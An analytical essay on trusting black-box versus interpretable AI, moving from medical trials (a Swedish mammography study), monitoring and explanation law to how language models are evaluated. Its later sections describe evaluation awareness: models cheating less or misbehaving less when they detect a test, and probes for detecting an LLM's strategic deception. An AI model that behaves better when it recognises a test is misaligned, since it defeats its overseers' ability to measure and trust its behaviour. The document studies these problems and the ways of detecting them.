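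Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. If a process produces trustworthy results most of the time, people are justified in believing its next result, even if they can't follow the process. A doctor could therefore trust an opaque program's recommended chemotherapy dose, given evidence that the program is reliable. That evidence can come from comparing its outputs with known answers and experiments, from checking that its results don't depend on arbitrary modelling choices, from its record in earlier use, and from expert judgement.

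They add that if a second program produces the explanation, the doctor then needs a reason to trust that program. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a rule list or a scoring system, which needs no second program to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma do not think that a reliable prediction tells a doctor what to do. Suppose a model predicts that a premature baby has a 15% risk of a dangerous infection. Antibiotics have side effects, so a doctor has to weigh the harm *h* of treating a healthy baby against the benefit *b* of treating an infected one early. Treatment is worthwhile if the risk *p* satisfies

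$$p > \frac{h}{h+b}$$

A doctor who thinks the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm would treat any baby with a risk above 10%. One who thinks it is four times the harm would treat only babies with a risk above 20%. They could trust the model equally and still disagree about whether to treat a baby whose risk is between 10% and 20%.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that an opaque model can hide judgements of this kind. If a program recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient may not be able to find out whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain.

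They also question the comparison with drugs. Aspirin works the same way every year, but developers update classifiers, and the world a classifier describes can change. In their example, a model correctly learns that patients from one postcode tend to have more serious cancers because of a toxic factory there. If the factory closes, the model may then overstate the danger, leading some patients to have surgery they do not need.

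One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen points out that doctors can usually expect a drug to have a similar effect outside the trial, while a classifier can fail at another hospital in the same city. A system that detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists during development could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that hospitals can foresee such failures if developers disclose what data they used, and that an explanation of each output would not help much. They seem right about the lighting, but nobody could have learned from a list of data sources that a network used the word "portable".

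### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for validating a tool in use comes from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a commercial program sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

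The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors later diagnose before the next screening or within two years. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) gives the counts.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
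| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance, although ecancer presents it as an established reduction. The researchers had set a more modest goal in advance, which was to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and they narrowly met it.

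The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks. If the women screened with AI had had interval cancers at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 93 instead of 82, and the share found at screening would still have been

$$\frac{338}{338+93} \approx 78.4\%$$

So more than two-thirds of the rise comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and would have occurred even if AI had prevented no interval cancers. Some of those additional cancers were probably dangerous and caught early. Others may have grown too slowly to ever harm the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Véliz and colleagues point out that only randomized trials can reveal such overtreatment. This trial may do so if the researchers follow the same women through later screenings.

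Radiologists also had to do 44% fewer readings with AI. A programme that finds more cancers, raises no more false alarms and needs far less of radiologists' time is a clear improvement, and showing this did not require understanding the network. The result also reflects how radiologists responded to the AI, which an accuracy score leaves out. But a radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not support letting a black box decide alone. Blackman and Veerapen, who otherwise doubt that medical AI needs to be explainable, find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling.

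### How far a trial's result extends

The Swedish trial used one program, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it did not record the women's race or ethnicity. It also tested only one way of using the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares it with two other prospective studies. In one, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers found by about 4%, which could be due to chance. In the other, in Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, adding AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review calculates an average effect for the three studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. A hospital therefore needs a trial that matches how it plans to use the AI.

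A trial also tests one version of a program, and software companies release new versions faster than researchers can follow patients. The Swedish researchers enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and published the full results in January 2026. By then a newer version of the program had been available to clinics for more than a year. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 117,709 mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme and found an AUC of 0.928 for the new version and 0.908 for the old one.

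Individual results changed more than this suggests. Both versions score mammograms from 1 to 10. Among 200 women who later had interval cancers, the old version gave the top score to 90 and the new version to 89, but only 66 women got it from both. The new version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled for false alarms, up from 25.2% with the old version.

The new version is probably better overall, but Larsen and colleagues worked with old images, so they could not measure how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Regulators have to decide how large an update can be before it needs a new trial. Requiring a trial for every update will leave patients with outdated software, but if no update needs one, the original trial's results will soon be a poor guide to the product on sale.

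Trials are poor at detecting rare failures. To be 95% confident that a fault affects fewer than one case in 10,000, testers need to see about 30,000 cases without it. Trials can also miss poor performance in small groups. A group that made up 5% of the women screened with AI in Sweden would have had only about 21 cancers, too few to tell whether the program worked well for that group.

Some decisions are hard to test. A court can't release defendants at random to see who commits a crime. It could still randomly choose which judges see a risk score and compare the results, so the common claim that criminal justice rules out trials is too strong. But no trial would reveal the crimes that jailed defendants would have committed if released, and a small county might need many years to collect enough cases.

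Larger trials can answer some of these questions, but few classifiers will ever get one as large as the trial England began in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Monitoring after deployment

Since a trial can't cover every hospital and version, Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, wants hospitals to monitor AI continuously once they introduce it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why. It tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers, including those that appeared later, while the first radiologist detected 43.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266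 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed so much from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram.

The error rate is the most useful thing to monitor, but also the slowest to measure. Suppose a program's detection rate falls from 80% to 70%. If a hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 100 cancers to have a three-in-four chance of noticing the fall. At the cancer rate in the Swedish trial, that means screening about 12,600 women and waiting two years for the interval cancers to appear.

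The share of women flagged is much quicker to check. If a program that normally flags 10% of mammograms starts to flag 15% after a change of scanner, the difference will be obvious within the first 1,000 women. But the program can flag the wrong women even if its flag rate stays the same, and the rate was nearly the same for the two versions that Larsen and colleagues compared. Explanations could help if used as Ghassemi recommends. If heat maps begin to highlight the edges of images soon after a hospital installs a new scanner, staff have a specific reason to investigate before the missed cancers appear.

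### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger rule would ban deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that case might count as false advertising. The weaker rule would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Both rules conflict with London's argument less than they might seem to. London objects to giving up accuracy, and the stronger rule applies only when a readable model is just as accurate. If no readable model could match the Swedish mammography program, the rule would allow it. Rudin and London mainly disagree about how often readable models match the accuracy of unreadable ones and who should have to prove it.

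Rudin thinks only policy can remove the obstacle of trade secrets. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if anyone could calculate the model's predictions by hand. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and expects such work to attract universities and charities. This could work for a parole score, which needs only a modest dataset. The proposal is less convincing for products that are expensive to develop, and Rudin accepts that a rule applied too broadly could drive companies out of useful work.

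Secrecy can also do harm, because the company that profits from a model does not suffer from its mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter's secret model. The model rated the air as good for outdoor activities when other models showed that it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin doubts that outsiders will ever learn what went wrong, but she admits that BreezoMeter might never have developed the technology if it had been required to publish its models.

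Companies also say that people would cheat a published model. Rudin replies that a model is easy to cheat only if it measures the wrong things. If a credit score rewarded only creditworthiness, applicants could raise it only by becoming better borrowers. This is a good answer for parole, since prisoners can't change their age or their earlier arrests, but a weak one for fraud detection, where criminals can avoid almost every useful sign once it is public, for example by sending $4,900 if they know that a bank checks transfers above $5,000.

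Many organizations also have nobody trained to build interpretable models. Rudin's view that the extra work is worth doing is plausible for a state prison system that will use a score on thousands of people. A small clinic could not do the work alone, but it could use a published model and test it on its own patients.

The hardest question for the stronger rule is who decides that two models perform equally well. If "equal" means that a test found no significant difference, a small test will make almost any two models equal. If it means identical scores, a company can keep its black box by winning by a tenth of a point. A regulator could borrow the method of the Swedish trial and set a margin in advance. Let δ be the largest loss of accuracy that the regulator will accept, and *d* the share of cases in which exactly one of the models is right. If the models are in fact equally accurate, the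 number of test cases needed for an 80% chance of showing that the readable one is within the margin is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.64+0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

With *d* at 6%, a margin of one percentage point requires about 3,700 cases, and half a point requires nearly 15,000. Many medical datasets are smaller than that.

The regulator would also have to choose how to measure performance, and a bad choice can hide a serious fault, as predicted costs did for the health-risk software. Models that perform equally well on held-out data may not do so in use, so the comparison should include data from the places that will use the model.

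The weaker rule avoids some of these problems, because the buyer decides whether a small difference matters. But the company that sells the black box would also build the alternative, and would have an incentive to build a bad one. Rudin expects fear of criticism to keep companies careful, but critics could check the work only if they had the data, and they often can't get medical or court records. The comparison would be more convincing if an independent body held the data and invited others to beat the black box, as when the FICO competition let Rudin's team show that its readable model did as well as a black box.

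Under both rules, companies could also exploit Rudin's flexible definition of "interpretable" by describing a model with thousands of terms as readable.

### Combining a score with outside facts

Judges and doctors often know important facts that are missing from a model's inputs. Rudin argues that a black box makes it very hard to decide how much such facts should change the model's prediction. For example, judges who use COMPAS have to adjust for the seriousness of the current charge themselves.

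The man leaving prison had a score of 2, which gave him a 73.1% risk of rearrest. Suppose the parole board learns that he recently threatened a former victim and that, according to research, such threats double the odds of rearrest. His odds were 73.1 to 26.9, or about 2.7 to 1. Doubling them gives about 5.4 to 1, a risk of 84.5%.

The board could do the same sum with a probability from a black box, but it would not know whether that probability already reflected the threat, perhaps through a prison disciplinary record. If it did, the board would count the threat twice. With the scoring system, the board can see that only arrests and age affect the result.

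Seeing the features does not show exactly how much to adjust the score, because people who make threats may also have more arrests, so the score may already reflect part of the extra risk. It is also uncertain how well people would adjust it. In the apartment experiments, seeing a model's weights made people worse at correcting its mistake. A published model allows the adjustment, but a parole board would probably need training or a written table of adjustments to do it well.

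### Legal rights to an explanation

A trial measures the average benefit, which is little use to someone who thinks a model was wrong about them. European and American laws give some of these people a right to information.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person only if a contract requires them, a law allows them or the person explicitly consents. Organizations relying on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "right to an explanation" comes from debates about these articles. The regulation mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in its introductory recitals, which are not binding.

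In 2019 Rudin wrote that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU Court of Justice gave a partial answer in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as too great a risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might satisfy the requirement by telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

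"Actually applied" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. A surrogate like ProPublica's, which used race to imitate a model that may not use it, would presumably fail. But a company could satisfy the court's own example just by rerunning the model with different data, so the explanation has to be true but can leave out most of the model.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. Unlike publication, this procedure would not let outside researchers look for faults, but it would have helped someone like Glenn Rodríguez, who could not show that a mistake on his form had changed his score.

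These rights cover only decisions made without real human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A woman whose radiologist considered an AI's marks and then decided independently would probably have no claim.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. Article 86 lets people who are seriously affected by a decision ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, but generally not to AI that the Act treats as high-risk because it is part of a medical device. Other articles require developers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy, monitor them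 after release, and make their output interpretable enough for organizations to use properly. None of these articles sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful, or requires an interpretable model where one would be adequate.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Claims under Article 86 may also have to wait, because they depend on a system being classified as high-risk.

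American credit law is older and in some ways stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to the official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The law therefore requires the reasons to be faithful, but only to a limited extent, because the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

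Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different reasons.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of late payments | 40 points | 50 points | 70 points |
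| Time in current job | 10 points | 30 points | 35 points |

Compared with people who barely qualified, the applicant lost the most points for time in the job (20, against 10 for late payments). Compared with everyone, the applicant lost the most for late payments (30, against 25 for time in the job). Both reasons accurately reflect the scoring system, so even a fully readable model can have more than one correct explanation for the same result.

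With a scoring system, the lender can read these differences directly from the table of points. A black box has no such table, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that oversees consumer lending, warned that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular is only guidance, but the regulation itself requires lenders to give accurate reasons. A lender that cannot do so with a black box has to use a simpler model, which is close to what Rudin wants.

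American defendants have weaker protection than credit card applicants. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though the defendant could not find out how the tool's developer had calculated it. The court required written warnings to judges about the tool's limits and prohibited them from letting the score decide the sentence.

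## Large language models and the limits of behavioural tests

A hospital could also use a large language model (LLM) as a classifier. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, and then to follow instructions. Staff could paste in a radiologist's report and ask for "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The same LLM can write to the patient, answer a question about drug doses or, when connected to other software, book the next scan.

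Most of the earlier argument still holds for the narrow task. The hospital can label a random sample of its own reports and calculate the LLM's accuracy with a margin of error. The kind of replacement that Rudin recommends is harder to find. A scoring system might replace an LLM that predicts risk from a table of ages and blood tests, but no short list of rules about words will cover every way a doctor can write that pneumonia seems unlikely. The general system has no interpretable substitute, so a ban on black boxes where an interpretable model performs as well would never apply to it.

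### Tests of an open-ended system

In the X-ray example, P described the patients who arrive at one emergency department. For a general assistant, P would have to describe everything people will ask it to do, and nobody can draw a random sample of that. Many requests also have no single right answer to use as a label. Developers usually write test prompts themselves or reuse prompts that caused problems before, so the failure rate on these prompts does not estimate the failure rate in use.

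In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get closer to a random sample. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on real traffic. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

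Reusing the previous model's rates would reproduce much of that correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For the GPT-5.4 release, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change, though they were more useful for the rates that did change substantially. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which the researchers expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

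### When a model can recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. It weakens the i.i.d. guarantee because test cases differ from future cases in a feature the model can use, namely the signs that they are tests.

Suppose a model treats a share *h* of test cases and a share *q* of real cases as tests. It behaves badly in a share b_T of the cases it treats as tests and b_R of the others. If nothing else differs, then

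$$\text{measured rate} - \text{real rate} = (h-q)(b_T-b_R)$$

Suppose *h* is 90%, *q* is 10%, b_T is 1% and b_R is 5%. Testers would measure bad behaviour in 1.4% of cases, while users would meet it in 4.6%. With 10,000 test cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2% to 1.6%. More cases would narrow the interval around 1.4%, so it would still exclude the users' rate of 4.6%. A hospital can detect an ordinary distribution shift by testing a classifier on its own patients, but a new test of a language model might contain the same signs that it is a test.

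The error that evaluation awareness causes in behavioural tests disappears if the model cannot tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same way in both. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the second property "evaluation invariance".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This rate is not quite *h*, because considering a possibility is weaker than acting on it. It also doesn't measure *q*. If the model considered the same possibility in 96% of real conversations, it would not be distinguishing them from evaluations.

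*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 LLMs could distinguish transcripts of evaluations (413) from transcripts of real use (333). The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. Because the study asked the models directly, these results don't measure how often models make the distinction unprompted.

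The benchmark may also have contained a shortcut. Every model rated real conversations written by one version of Claude as most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. An evaluation-awareness score can therefore partly measure how well a model recognizes another model's style.

Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and found that all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

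A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) had a different result. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the figures come from a single artificial task. But if the direction of the error depends on the model and the test, developers can't correct a score by adding a fixed safety margin.

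Testers can try to make tests harder for a model to recognize. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real traffic. This is easier for a hospital that uses an LLM only to sort reports, because it can send test reports and real reports through the same software with the same instructions.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers who can see inside an LLM have another source of evidence. As the LLM processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes this list, **a**, as its input. Researchers label examples, perhaps as "test" and "real use", and fit weights **w** and a constant *c* so that

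$$\Pr(\text{test}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+c)}}$$

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The activations therefore contain information about the difference, but this result doesn't show whether the models use it. The probes are also classifiers judged by a test score, and they might rely on something incidental, such as tidier formatting in the evaluation prompts.

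A sparse autoencoder does not need labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list **z**, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Training typically minimizes

$$\lVert \mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where **â** is the rebuilt list and λ sets the penalty for using many entries. Researchers call the entries features, and try to name each one by examining the texts that activate it.

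Once researchers have found a feature, they can change it and see how the model's behaviour changes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed features related to "fake or suspicious content", the model was less likely to mention that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This is better evidence than a probe's score, because it suggests that the features affected behaviour. It also suggests that the model's ordinary test results were too favourable.

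For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readings of the model's internals to look for transcripts in which awareness of being tested affected a real choice. It found this in 43% of its automated audits, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't use the 43% figure to correct the audit's results.

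### Three standards for interpretation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that reading a model could itself count as evaluation, because it could reveal faults that scores miss. They attach a condition, which is that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
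|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Linear probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. One example is the claim that a concept bottleneck model grades arthritis from knee X-rays using named signs. If it does, correcting a sign should change the grade, and in one study experts' corrections significantly improved the predictions. Claims based on attention maps, which show how heavily an LLM weights each earlier word, are often not falsifiable, because researchers tend to describe what a model did without specifying what result would count against the description.

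A reproducible finding holds across repeated runs and on new kinds of data. Lee and colleagues think probes meet this standard, but they describe a feature for refusing requests that did not. Researchers had found it with a sparse autoencoder trained on chat conversations, and it failed to carry over when the same LLM processed ordinary web text.

An interpretation is predictive only if it implies what the model will do in conditions nobody has tested. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man. One of its units becomes active before the model chooses the masculine Spanish word for "the". The unit might represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data are consistent with both. The two interpretations imply different behaviour on a sentence about a female doctor, so testers can use such a sentence to distinguish them.

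None of the four families fully meets all three standards, so the paper is better read as a proposal than as a report of success. The standards don't remove the need for behavioural tests, because a prediction about real use has to be checked against real use, and a probe that works on test transcripts might fail on real ones. Interpretation can make testing more efficient by giving people something specific to check.

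### A success and a failure on new data

Probes have performed well on some demanding tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple cases, such as statements by an LLM instructed to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on quite different situations, including one in which the LLM concealed insider trading. The AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, a probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

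The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence, and a calculation supports them. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, then in every 100,000 replies the probe would flag about 97 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about one flagged reply in eleven would be deceptive.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. A probe limited to about 20 autoencoder features did well on held-out prompts of the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on the new ones. The autoencoder features did not generalize better here, as might have been expected of features that people could name. Held-out accuracy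 did not reveal this problem, just as it fails to reveal such problems in the models that these methods are meant to explain.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Some researchers would prefer to build LLMs that people can understand from the start. Almost all LLMs are transformers, a type of network in which most units connect to many others. In a weight-sparse transformer, training keeps only the largest weights in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. The share kept shrinks gradually during training, and may end up below 1%. Each unit then takes input from only a few others, which makes it easier to trace a circuit, the small set of connections that performs a particular task.

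*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared sparse and ordinary transformers that were about equally good at predicting text. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. The researchers checked that these circuits were sufficient and necessary for the tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

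For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model worse at its tasks, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). When the number of non-zero weights was held fixed, a larger model was both more capable and easier to interpret. But larger models require more computation. If only 1% of its weights are non-zero, a sparse model needs weight tables 100 times larger to have as many non-zero weights as an ordinary model, and standard chips save little time by skipping scattered zeros.

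Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate therefore has much less support for large language models than for tables of patient data. The successes in interpreting these models also concern simple behaviours, and understanding how a model completes a line of code does little to explain how it would weigh a patient's symptoms.

### Which of Rudin's objections apply

Rudin objects that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. This applies to sparse autoencoders, which never reconstruct the activations perfectly and could lose something that matters. It does not apply to a probe, which is used to answer one question, not to imitate the LLM.

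Her point that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features applies less to both methods, since they start from the model's own activations. A related problem remains, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Lee and colleagues mention a similar case in natural language inference, where one sentence of a pair often gives away the answer. Models trained on both sentences had access to that clue but did not necessarily rely on it. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by changing the activations, although such changes often have side effects or work on only some inputs.

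Anyone who uses a probe or an autoencoder also has two systems to troubleshoot, as Rudin warns. A weight-sparse transformer mostly avoids this problem because its circuits are parts of the model itself. The problem returns if researchers use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations, and researchers would have to check that translation as well.

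Secrecy remains an obstacle for all of these methods. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to need only a model's replies, because outsiders can't examine the activations of the leading closed models. A hospital that buys access to one of these models has to rely on the developer, or on an evaluator the developer has given access, for any evidence about the model's internals.
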